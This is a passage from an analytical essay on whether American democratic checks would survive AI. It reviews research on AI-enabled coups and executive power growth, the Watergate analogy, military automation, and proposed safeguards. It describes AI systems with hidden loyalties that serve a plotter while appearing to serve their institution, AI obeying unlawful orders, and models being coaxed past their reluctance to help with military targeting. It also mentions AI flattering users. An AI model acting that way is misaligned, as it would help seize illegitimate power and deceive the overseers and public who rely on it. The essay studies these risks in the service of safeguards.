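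Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that V-Dem's researchers are too optimistic. The turnarounds V-Dem counts include the Netherlands after the German occupation and Argentina after a military coup, which have little in common with the gradual erosion of democracy by an elected leader. In more than half of the 68 cases where a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end. Among countries that lost democracy and regained it since 1994, nearly 90 percent failed to keep the recovered level for five years. Only Mali and Malawi kept it that long, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

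Their objection is good, but it applies less well to the United States. The 90 percent figure leaves out countries such as Brazil and Poland, where democracy declined but recovered before breaking down, and many of the countries it includes started with weak institutions. Nord and Lindberg cite research finding that long democratic experience and a strong judiciary make a breakdown less likely. They also listed the United States among the recent survivors in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, but V-Dem then recorded the largest one-year fall in democracy in American history.

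Even a lasting recovery can leave some steps in place. Poland's Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists after 2015. After the party lost power in 2023, the tribunal obstructed the new government's reforms, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, used his veto against them. Poland's score in 2025 was still below its 2015 level. This resembles the version of the model in which a defeat stops later steps but leaves some earlier ones in place.

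All these figures concern declines large enough for V-Dem to detect, most of them under leaders whom voters could eventually replace. They are much weaker evidence about powers that build up over generations under both parties, because removing one president leaves the next with the same powers. New governments abroad have often been reluctant to give up the powers they inherited. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 on a promise to restore democracy, after the previous government had jailed him on trumped-up treason charges. His government decriminalised criticism of the president, but later prevented opposition parties from organising and brought in an intrusive cybercrime law. By 2025 V-Dem again classed Zambia as an autocracy.

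## AI risk modelled as a sudden seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy, although taking power openly and illegally is the kind of flagrant abuse that American checks may handle best. Coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse, and AI could do the helpers' work.

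"AI-Enabled Coups" (April 2025) is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. This would take systems far beyond those available when the report was published. Its main concern is heads of state, military officials and the executives of leading AI companies. None of them would need to plan a coup from the start. According to the report, it is more plausible that someone would begin by seeking a moderate amount of power and then keep going.

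### Why coups have needed so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded around the world between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt. Davidson and colleagues explain that soldiers in those countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A dictator who has already taken power still needs civil servants to collect taxes and run prisons, and workers can resist by striking.

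Suppose a plot needs fifty people, and each has a 5 percent chance of stopping it by refusing or telling someone. If they decide independently, there is about an 8 percent chance that nobody stops it. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 77 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even partial automation matters. The AI systems replacing the other forty-five people wouldn't restore the lost resistance, because copies of one model will tend to respond to the same order in the same way.

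In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) writes that soldiers normally obey, since otherwise the army would fall apart, but have a little room to question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is "manifestly unlawful". Torges calls this independence a safety valve, because it keeps a bad order from spreading automatically to everyone below. Automation has begun to remove it at the lowest level. Under the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. Torges thinks the danger depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force, so it grows long before every soldier has been replaced.

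### How AI could replace the helpers

Davidson and colleagues name three things that would raise the risk, one of which is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. They expect strong pressure for government and military AI to obey the law as well as orders, but they fear that leaders will overcome it, especially in a crisis. A president has a legitimate claim to direct the armed forces, and what the law requires is often unclear. Although the unitary executive theory does not make an illegal order legal, it strengthens the president's claim, because a White House lawyer can argue that software doing an official's job should be under the president's control, as the official would be.

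An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while serving someone else, as a spy does. The authors think company executives are the most likely to create these loyalties, because they control how the systems are made. Congress and the press can object to an open loyalty, but a hidden one might not be discovered until it was too late.

Their other concern is exclusive access, where a few people have AI much more capable than anyone else's. Rivals with equally good systems could keep one another in check. But companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive or a president could demand fuller access than others get, citing productivity or national security. Hidden loyalties would then be harder to find, since outside auditors would have weaker tools.

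*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power isn't enough to establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. We can check such an explanation against Watergate, because historians know in detail who did what to stop Nixon.

### Nixon's opponents, if AI had held their jobs

| What stopped Nixon | Whom it depended on | If AI did that person's work |
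|---|---|---|
| CIA and tax officials refused or stalled | Officials who thought the requests improper | Survives only if the AI puts the law above the president |
| Leaks kept the story alive | An FBI official willing to meet a reporter | Probably lost, since few governments would want AI that contacts reporters |
| McCord, Dean and Butterfield talked | Insiders who feared prison or wouldn't lie under oath | Lost as testimony, though the AI's records might replace it |
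| Richardson and his deputy refused to fire Cox | Officials whose departure alarmed the public | Mostly lost, since an AI has no career to give up |
| Courts ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes | Judges, who needed evidence and obedience | Judges remain, but with less evidence and perhaps less obedience |
| Congress prepared to remove him | Legislators, who needed proof and public support | Remains, if Congress learns what happened in time |

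AI could replace most of the officials and aides in this table. Judges, legislators and the vice president would keep their jobs, because the Constitution gives those jobs to people, so AI could not have taken Mike Pence's place in January 2021. But the courts and Congress acted largely on what insiders had told them, and they took two years to force Nixon from office. They would have far less time to respond to a sudden seizure of power.

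Refusing an order did not always stop it. Bork fired Cox after two other officials refused to, but their departure mattered because it was how the public learned that something was badly wrong. If an AI had simply carried out the order, the public would have had no such warning.

Nixon's tapes did more than any witness to end his presidency, and AI systems can log every instruction they receive. A president who worked through AI might therefore leave better evidence than Nixon did, provided that people outside the White House held copies of the logs and the president couldn't switch the logging off. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving the logs of powerful systems to several independent parties. But investigators didn't know to ask for Nixon's tapes until a witness, Butterfield, told them the tapes existed.

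Watergate also never tested the check that matters most in a coup, soldiers' refusal to obey, because Nixon didn't order troops to keep him in office. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger (no relation to the historian), was worried enough in the last days to tell commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. That precaution depended on having human commanders to tell.

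### How fast the armed forces will automate

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. He is writing about AI acting on its own, but many of his points about the armed forces also apply to human plotters. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its weapons are locked up, disconnected from the internet, and useless without a crew. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

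The military is also slow to change. Its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, from unreliable technology to the need for human commanders to approve strikes. Steckler notes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

A president plotting a coup would have an advantage over a rogue AI, because the president already commands these forces and wouldn't have to break into anything. But as long as weapons need crews, the president would still have to persuade the crews to go along, which has long been an obstacle to coups.

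Office software is spreading much faster. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal generative AI platform, went live 54 days after the order to build it, according to the think tank CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Within about six months it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the defence workforce. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. These tools don't replace infantry, but they could reduce the number of analysts and staff officers who see a given order, leaving fewer officials like Mark Felt who know enough to leak it.

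It is hard to say whether the weapons will catch up soon. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that laser-guided bombs and other Cold War inventions spent years in limited trials before the military relied on them, but contrasts AI with technologies that stalled in this way. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes America's difficulty as institutional rather than technological. This is only partly reassuring, because a president can remove some institutional barriers by order. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that the Pentagon has already spent 18 months removing barriers that no statute required, but predicts that only a few offices will adopt AI early unless the department builds up its workforce and infrastructure.

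Steckler himself expects that a total war with an equally strong enemy would lower most of the barriers, but that some would remain very hard to overcome. Congress and the courts have also deferred most to presidents during wars, so the military might automate fastest when the other checks were weakest.

### Whether a seizure would need much force

Davidson and colleagues think a plotter could seize power without automating the whole military. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forces this small can't defeat the rest of an army, so they rely on other troops staying out of it, because those troops fear bloodshed, think the coup has support, or don't understand what is happening until it is over. Once most people believe the plotters have won, resisting alone looks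 pointless.

These examples are more useful for explaining how coups succeed than for predicting one in Washington. All three countries had been independent for less than 25 years, and French troops put Gabon's president back in office within days. American officers have never lived through a coup at home and would probably expect their colleagues to resist one. That expectation helps protect against a coup, but it could weaken if officers no longer knew which parts of the force would obey whom.

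A plotter who controlled Washington would still face fifty state governments, which run elections and have their own courts and police. An open seizure would give all of them a reason to act at the same time, and it resembles the single large step that usually fails in the step-size model. But a careful plotter would leave the open seizure until last. By then, AI loyal to the plotter might already be doing much of the federal government's work, and strikes by public employees would achieve less if software could replace them.

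Competition between AI developers is another obstacle. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that only four groups trained very expensive models in the two decades to 2020, while more than twenty did so afterward. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year, which helps rivals catch up. They still expect fewer companies at the frontier, because staying there costs more every year and AI may speed up its own development. Davidson puts a 40 percent chance on better software alone bringing three years of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A rival four months behind would then have little chance of keeping a plotter in check. If progress does not speed up that much, competition would protect much better against a company executive. It would do less against a president, who might need only one willing supplier.

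### Safeguards and their difficulties

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Independent auditors would search for hidden loyalties, and legislators from more than one party, regulators and other outsiders would get access to the best systems. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries.

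Law-following AI could have an advantage over human officials in resisting unlawful orders. An official who refuses an order does not know whether others will too, but if a model reliably refuses, all its copies will refuse.

But the AI would have to decide what the law is. If it always deferred to the Supreme Court, the justices could use it to take power. Soldiers wouldn't obey a Court that announced it was running the government, and Davidson and colleagues don't want AI to obey one either. If the AI relied on its own reading of the law's text, someone might find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Presidents also usually have a legal opinion they can cite. An AI that treated Justice Department memos as law would have accepted the ones on brutal interrogations until Jack Goldsmith withdrew them.

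*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) mainly advises testing systems on as many strange cases as possible. It warns that following instructions, following the law and avoiding concentrated power will sometimes conflict. Davidson imagines a general who commands an armoured corps made up entirely of autonomous machines. He argues that society can't treat such an army as just another tool, like a gun that fires at whoever its owner points it at.

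*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a hidden loyalty, but checking the model's training data worked much better.

Torges borrows ideas from nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force under the control of a few people. Militaries can verify that an order is genuine, limit how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and require a second party to approve major orders or let subordinates refuse illegal ones. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two measures, which protect them from hackers and malfunctions. They tend to resist the third because it constrains them, but it would do the most to stop a coup by a president.

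Buying military AI from several suppliers helps only if no single group can block every way the country could recover from a seizure of power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) treats this as what mathematicians call a hitting-set problem. Each way of recovering depends on a set of people and systems, and a group can block every recovery if it can disable at least one member of each set. Three suppliers would be little better than one, for example, if the same official could change the orders that all their systems follow.

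### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Anthropic has made some progress toward AI that refuses to help seize power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", as quoted in the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

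This is the sort of rule Davidson and colleagues asked for, but the company can rewrite it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks the company should have that freedom for now, because the document is an early draft and circumstances will change quickly. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for shaping the model's behaviour rather than a source of legal liability. Training may also fail to produce reliable refusals. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that researchers easily got around most commercial models' reluctance to help with military targeting.

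A government can also change suppliers. *Perilous surrender* (Kampmark, 2026), a critical opinion piece, says the US government has banned Anthropic from supplying it with AI because of the company's guardrails. If a president can replace an AI that refuses with one that doesn't, the refusal, much like Richardson's, may alarm the public but won't stop the order.

The government's own rules are weaker. Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Steckler calls deliberately loose. As of August 2026, the administration had kept the policy, which was due for an update by September. Such a rule offers little protection if the commander exercising that judgment is plotting to seize power. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged legislators in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails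 on Military Use of AI* to add firmer limits through the annual defence bill.

Oversight could be abused as well. A reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that a cynical leader could use the danger of a coup to justify putting allies in charge of AI companies. Congress might prefer an independent regulator, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire its members.

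Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but reply that some, such as limits a supplier builds into its product, are not under the leader's control. They also think politicians and executives have a reason to agree on limits before any of them knows who would be able to take over. That reason weakens once one of them has a clear lead.

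### When the American record would still be a guide

Suppose that insiders would stop 70 percent of attempted seizures, and that courts, Congress and the public would stop two thirds of the rest. Together they would stop 90 percent. If AI replaced the insiders and obeyed the plotter, the outside checks would still stop two thirds of attempts, provided they worked as well as before. But those checks have relied on insiders to provide evidence and obey their decisions, so they might stop only a third. The plotter's chance of success would then rise from 10 percent to 67 percent, even if the Constitution stayed the same and judges were as courageous as before.

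The resilient checks narrative is a good guide to seizures of power as long as people operate the weapons, run the investigations and carry out court orders. It could still be a good guide after heavy automation if the AI put the law above any individual, outsiders could inspect it and hold its records, and the president's opponents had systems about as good as the president's. It would be a poor guide if one person could retrain or replace the AI at will, or if the government had rushed it into service because of a war before anyone tested whom it would obey.

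In late 2026, the first situation still largely holds for armed force. Most military drones still need a pilot, and Steckler notes that even large attack drones need crews to load them onto catapults and launch them. It holds less well for intelligence work, where AI already helps choose targets.

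## AI risk modelled as slow growth of executive power

A president could also use AI to gain a great deal of power without openly breaking the law. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein treats this as the next stage of the growth that Schlesinger described. Presidents have often gained from new technology. Abraham Lincoln ran much of the Civil War from Washington by telegraph, and Franklin Roosevelt used radio to appeal directly to the public. But presidents still depended on people to do the watching, writing and enforcing, which limited how much they could do. Rozenshtein thinks AI will remove that limit, and that the systems of 2025 or the next few years would be capable enough to do it.

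He describes five mechanisms. In each, AI removes a practical limit, and existing legal doctrine lets the president take advantage.

| What grows | Practical limit that AI removes | Legal doctrine that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies are rare and eventually end | Courts defer to presidents on national security |
| Enforcement | Agencies can't find or pursue most offenders | The president must "take Care" that the laws are executed |
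| Government messaging | Propaganda takes writers, time and money | The First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech |
| Secret military and intelligence operations | People act slowly enough for others to intervene, and can explain themselves | Courts avoid "political questions" and protect state secrets |
| Control of the bureaucracy | One person can't supervise millions | The unitary executive theory |

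Control of the bureaucracy determines how fully the president directs the executive branch, while the other mechanisms widen the branch's scope. It would also strengthen those mechanisms, since a president who used software to run every agency could use an emergency power in all of them at once.

### Emergencies that leave machinery behind

Rozenshtein imagines a foreign attack on the power grid. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI starts monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack ends in two days, but the monitoring continues. This closely follows Higgs's ratchet, and it resembles how companies kept handing telegrams to the government for thirty years after the Second World War. If AI makes such attacks frequent, the emergency may never clearly end. The president's own AI might also assess how serious the threat is.

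The limit he expects AI to remove is already weak, since roughly fifty national emergencies are in force. He is also too pessimistic about judges, who he says defer "almost automatically" when the government cites both national security and an emergency. One of his examples was Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, which the Supreme Court rejected four months after the lecture. Still, judges would probably give a president much more freedom during a blackout than over a fifty-year-old trade deficit.

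### Catching everyone

The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and far more regulations, so officials have always had to choose which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court generally left those choices to the agencies, partly because their resources are limited. If AI could identify every foreigner who had overstayed a visa and prepare the paperwork, the president could argue that faithfully executing the law permits, or even requires, pursuing all of them.

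AI enforcement could make the law much harsher without a vote in Congress, which often sets high penalties on the assumption that few offenders will face them. If a violation carries a $1,000 fine and the government catches one offender in twenty, breaking the rule costs $50 on average. If AI catches every offender, the average cost rises to $1,000 under the same statute.

Even if AI found every offender, immigration agents would still have to arrest people and hold them somewhere. A president who fined every driver for every offence would also soon face complaints from voters. It seems more likely, and more dangerous, that a president would use AI to find everyone's violations and then punish only some of them. Officials could target the president's critics and rely on the courts' reluctance to second-guess enforcement priorities. A defendant can object to selective prosecution, but must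 prove that the government singled them out for an improper reason, which is hard to do.

Law enforcement already accounts for a large share of some departments' AI projects. Brookings found that law enforcement was the purpose of 36 percent of the AI uses listed by the Department of Homeland Security and 54 percent of those listed by the Justice Department. These figures count projects, so they don't measure how many people each one affects or how much officials still decide.

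### Propaganda and secret operations

Rozenshtein illustrates information dominance with an example set in 2027. Congress is investigating a presidential scandal, and a White House AI system responds by sending people personalised messages. A parent in suburban Ohio reads that the investigation threatens police funding, and is shown fake local crime statistics. The law student next door reads that partisans are trampling on due process. A scandal can normally serve as a focal point for opposition, but after these messages the neighbours no longer agree on what the scandal is.

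The government speech doctrine doesn't cover everything the White House does in Rozenshtein's story, where it also persuades social media companies to bury news of the hearings. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the government dislikes. Persuasion without threats is much harder to challenge. But the president's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, so no White House has anything like this power over public opinion yet.

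Rozenshtein calls military and intelligence AI systems a "double black box", the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase, because even their designers can't fully explain what they do and secrecy laws keep outsiders from examining them. In his scenario, a foreign AI probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. A US military system detects it within 30 milliseconds, decides to counterattack, and disables the other country's air defences about three minutes later. An officer hears about it at 3:51, the president over breakfast, and congressional leaders when CNN reports it.

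The president is almost as powerless as Congress in this story. The executive branch can do more, but the president controls less of what it does, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the lecture. Somebody must have approved the rules under which the system attacked, and Congress could demand to review such rules in advance. But more time wouldn't guarantee a better result, since Congress failed to stop the war with Iran despite having months to do it.

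### An oracle for every official

Rozenshtein imagines a president controlling the bureaucracy through TrumpGPT, his name for an AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. He estimates that even the most studious presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 major issues and delegated the rest. The model could supply a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or organic food labelling, and officials would check their work against it. White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and correct any mistakes. Other systems could read officials' emails for signs of dissent, since courts give government employees little privacy in their work communications. *Slaughter* has made it easier to fire agency heads who object.

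In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith tested the idea on a recent case. That September, American forces attacked a boat in an operation against alleged Venezuelan drug smugglers, then struck it again. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith asked why a model trained on Trump would have done better than the defence secretary and the commander. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved the strike if he had expected no bad publicity, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and may not always exist.

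His better answer was that the model only has to outperform the existing chain of officials, and would matter most in decisions that no political appointee is watching. By volume, probably 99 percent of the executive branch's work is deciding individual cases, such as disability claims and import fees. He thinks it would be fairly easy to have a model score every asylum application and let the White House choose how strict the scoring should be. A president who wanted to admit more refugees could make it more lenient.

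Rozenshtein also scaled back his claim, saying he had no firm view on how far the idea could go and that even a 10 percent increase in presidential power would be a very big deal. This is much easier to defend than the "structural transformation of the presidency" he predicted in the lecture. It also fits a theory of slow growth better, because a 10 percent gain is more likely to go unchecked.

### What agencies were doing with AI by late 2026

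Goldsmith doubted that the government could build such a system within three to five years. The evidence so far mostly supports him.

Rozenshtein pointed out that federal uses of generative AI had increased ninefold in a year. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, confirms the increase but shows that it started from a tiny base. Eleven agencies reported 32 such uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

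The number of AI uses of all kinds listed by agencies has continued to grow, from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only about half of the 2025 uses, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of the increase also comes from better reporting. NASA alone listed 425 uses, a rise that FedScoop put at roughly 2,260 percent, which implies about 18 the year before. NASA therefore accounts for more than a fifth of the government's total increase, though it is an unlikely place to find growing presidential power.

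Rozenshtein's most striking example involves the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. In January 2025 the government offered federal workers a deferred resignation in an email headed "Fork in the Road". DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model made by Meta, to sort the replies, according to a WIRED report excerpted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. Anyone who wanted to leave only had to reply with the word "resign", so sorting the replies was a much simpler task than detecting disloyalty would be.

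DOGE then asked workers to list what they had accomplished each week. In the lecture, Rozenshtein said DOGE used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Six weeks later he told Goldsmith that he didn't know how far this had gone. Many workers would not have supplied the data anyway. The Justice Department told its staff they didn't need to respond, and the FBI director, Kash Patel, told his to "pause any responses", NBC Bay Area reported. Trump had appointed Patel, so even loyal officials can obstruct central control when they have an agency to protect.

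In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that DOGE was using AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment in workers' communications, including at the Environmental Protection Agency. DOGE didn't answer a request for comment from Fortune (2025). The evidence is thin, but it describes the kind of monitoring that Rozenshtein fears. The Army has confirmed using a tool called CamoGPT, and it reportedly used the tool to search its records for references to diversity programmes (Tech Policy Press). In that case AI helped apply a president's policy across a large organisation, though somebody still had to decide what to do with the results.

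At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia used AI to pick out contracts to cancel, which he labelled "munchable". He told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review. Staff said the process was so opaque that they couldn't tell who had made the final decisions. ProPublica later obtained the code and the model's instructions, and experts found serious flaws, including the use of older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Journalists could still investigate this system because it was unclassified and fairly simple.

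AI may also start to influence who joins the bureaucracy. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't require extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The memo may simply speed up hiring, but a later White House that wanted to favour loyal applicants could adjust software that agencies already used, and rejected applicants would have trouble finding out why they were turned down.

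None of these systems comes close to TrumpGPT. AI already does some of what Rozenshtein expected only by 2030, such as producing advanced mathematical proofs, so the technology is no longer the main obstacle. Agencies have been much slower to adopt it.

### A model that advises the president

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, expects the larger change to come from a single Oval Office model that draws information up from the whole government, rather than from many copies that push the president's opinions down.

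He sketches a hub-and-spoke system in which the president would talk to the hub, and the hub would consult separate AI agents for diplomacy, defence and the economy, or for tasks such as legal analysis and finding flaws in a plan. Keeping the agents' data apart could stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. A model might have caught the error, and Kennedy could have asked it to assess his advisers' proposals.

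DiNapoli considers such a model inevitable, partly because business leaders already rely on AI. In a survey by the software company SAP, 44 percent of senior executives said they would reverse a planned decision based on AI's advice. Executives' answers to a software company's survey aren't strong evidence of what presidents will do, but it is hard to imagine a future president refusing to use a tool that everyone around them has.

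The law would do little to prevent it. Most rules on government AI are executive orders or agency directives, which don't bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still limit the collection of Americans' data, and only the president can make some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill. DiNapoli also expected the Presidential Records Act of 1978, another reform that followed Watergate, to require the White House to keep at least some of the president's questions and the model's advice.

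On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared that last limit, the Presidential Records Act, unconstitutional and said the president no longer had to obey it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. In May, a federal judge, John Bates, ruled that the White House must keep following the act, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reported. If the Justice Department's view prevailed, a president could consult a powerful AI adviser and leave no record for Congress or historians.

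DiNapoli's model would increase the president's information advantage in foreign affairs, the advantage Schlesinger thought mattered most. It would do less about the trouble Truman foresaw for Eisenhower, because a well-informed president still needs officials to obey. DiNapoli's proposal therefore complements Rozenshtein's more than it replaces it. The model could also give bad advice. AI models tend to flatter their users, and DiNapoli warns that this could create an echo chamber in the Oval Office.

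### A research agenda for government AI

In May 2026 Rozenshtein returned to the subject with two colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026). They accept that AI has "yet to fundamentally transform" the executive branch, but expect that it eventually will, and that the president will benefit more than Congress or the courts. Data centres and AI models are easier to control centrally than the skills of millions of people. The executive branch also has one head and far more tasks to automate, while Congress has 535 members who rarely want the same thing.

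Like Davidson and colleagues, they worry that AI officials won't refuse unlawful orders or expose scandals. They add that AI could act before a judge can step in. If software wrongly cut off a million people's benefits overnight, the victims would have to seek compensation afterwards, which is harder to win from the federal government than from anyone else. An AI agent might also hack a rival politician's email without leaving proof that it worked for the government.

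Most of the article consists of questions for other researchers. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to obey court orders automatically, answer congressional subpoenas, or report abuses to Congress. They also ask whether Congress should approve each system separately, whether people should be able to claim damages when government AI violates their rights, and whether courts should still defer to agencies' expertise once judges have AI with comparable expertise.

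Automatic compliance with subpoenas would change a great deal, given that Don McGahn delayed his testimony for two years, but it is also the idea a president would fight hardest. Nixon's lawyers would have called it a violation of executive privilege, and a modern president would control the agency that maintained the software. Obedience to court orders seems more achievable because almost nobody claims a right to ignore them. But many orders are ambiguous, and the software's owners could use it to evade them as inventively as officials did in the disaster-relief case.

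### Whether bureaucratic friction deserves protection

Goldsmith raised a serious objection when he asked Rozenshtein why any of this is necessarily bad, since voters elect the president and nobody elects the bureaucracy. Officials can stall a lawful policy that millions of people voted for as easily as an illegal one, and Gerald Ford complained that they did this to presidents of both parties. Anyone who wants government to build more housing or process disability claims faster should be glad if officials could stall somewhat less.

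Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the power in the hands of a president they can't stand. He also thinks a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may express the public's will better than one person's preferences do. On this view, officials who delay a new president's orders may be defending a law passed by an earlier Congress, which voters also elected. Without such officials, policy could swing sharply every four years.

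When Goldsmith suggested that the AI might also be bound by law, Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and that Congress might lack the will or the constitutional power to require it. But he accepted that the argument then becomes the older one about the unitary executive and democracy. People convinced by Hamilton's case for a single accountable executive will find much to like in TrumpGPT.

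In principle, AI could improve accountability. A president could no longer blame a stubborn department for a failed policy, and software can record every decision. This would work only if people outside the White House could find out what the software had decided. In August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that their use of AI doesn't automatically create federal records, and that no single rule fits every case (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). That is sensible for an official who asks a chatbot to fix a sentence, but it leaves agencies to judge which other exchanges count as records. Voters would also hold the president responsible for thousands of "opinions" on matters the president had never thought about, and a president could disown any of them by blaming the model, much as presidents now blame the deep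 state.

Government can also keep some kinds of friction and remove others. O'Keefe and colleagues ask which kinds protect liberty and which merely waste time. Requiring a second signature on a drone strike probably protects liberty, while requiring a third copy of a travel form probably wastes time. In 2006, Katyal proposed designing useful friction deliberately. AI makes his proposal more urgent because an agency that automates a process may remove a safeguard nobody had noticed.

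### AI for judges, legislators and watchdogs

The other branches could use AI too, Congress to read thousands of pages of agency documents in a day and judges to test the government's claims. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, writes in the episode summary that one of the measures Hadshar finds most promising is making sure that several branches of government have the best AI systems.

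Some of this has begun, and *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, collects examples. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has used AI since 2024 for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. The District of Columbia's highest court consulted ChatGPT in a 2025 case about what counts as common knowledge. The French government built a model to help parliament handle amendments. By the end of 2024, a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States reported using AI, and another two fifths were considering it.

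These examples show that the other branches can adopt AI, perhaps with fewer obstacles than the Pentagon faces, since a judge can just open a chatbot. But looking up the meaning of a word doesn't restrain a president, and neither does drafting a bill faster if the president vetoes it. Schneier and Sanders also warn that AI could concentrate power inside a legislature if party leaders used it to write every member's positions, or inside the courts if most judges relied on one company's product.

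Watchdogs are trying to supervise the AI that agencies already have. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed a board to govern its AI, a strategy for generative AI and better rules for classifying risky uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). GAO and Congress had criticised the agency on AI before. Routine inspections like this can catch small problems without a scandal, but the repeated criticism suggests that the agency hadn't felt much pressure to act.

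Rozenshtein wants an inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to secret systems. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress scientific advice until Congress closed it in 1995. Both would help, but Congress's main problem lately has been a lack of will. Senators could have used better AI to learn more about the Iran war and still had no more reason to defy a president of their own party. Even the best model also needs data, and the executive branch holds most of it.

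### Losing power with no president involved

In Rozenshtein's account, someone at the centre gains power, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anybody necessarily taking it from them. These systems serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, the systems can drift away from what people want. Because each system influences the others, losing influence over one makes further losses in the rest harder to resist.

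The process could start while people are still at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, argues that workers will have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work fits human values less well, important work will gradually stop reflecting those values even though humans still do part of it.

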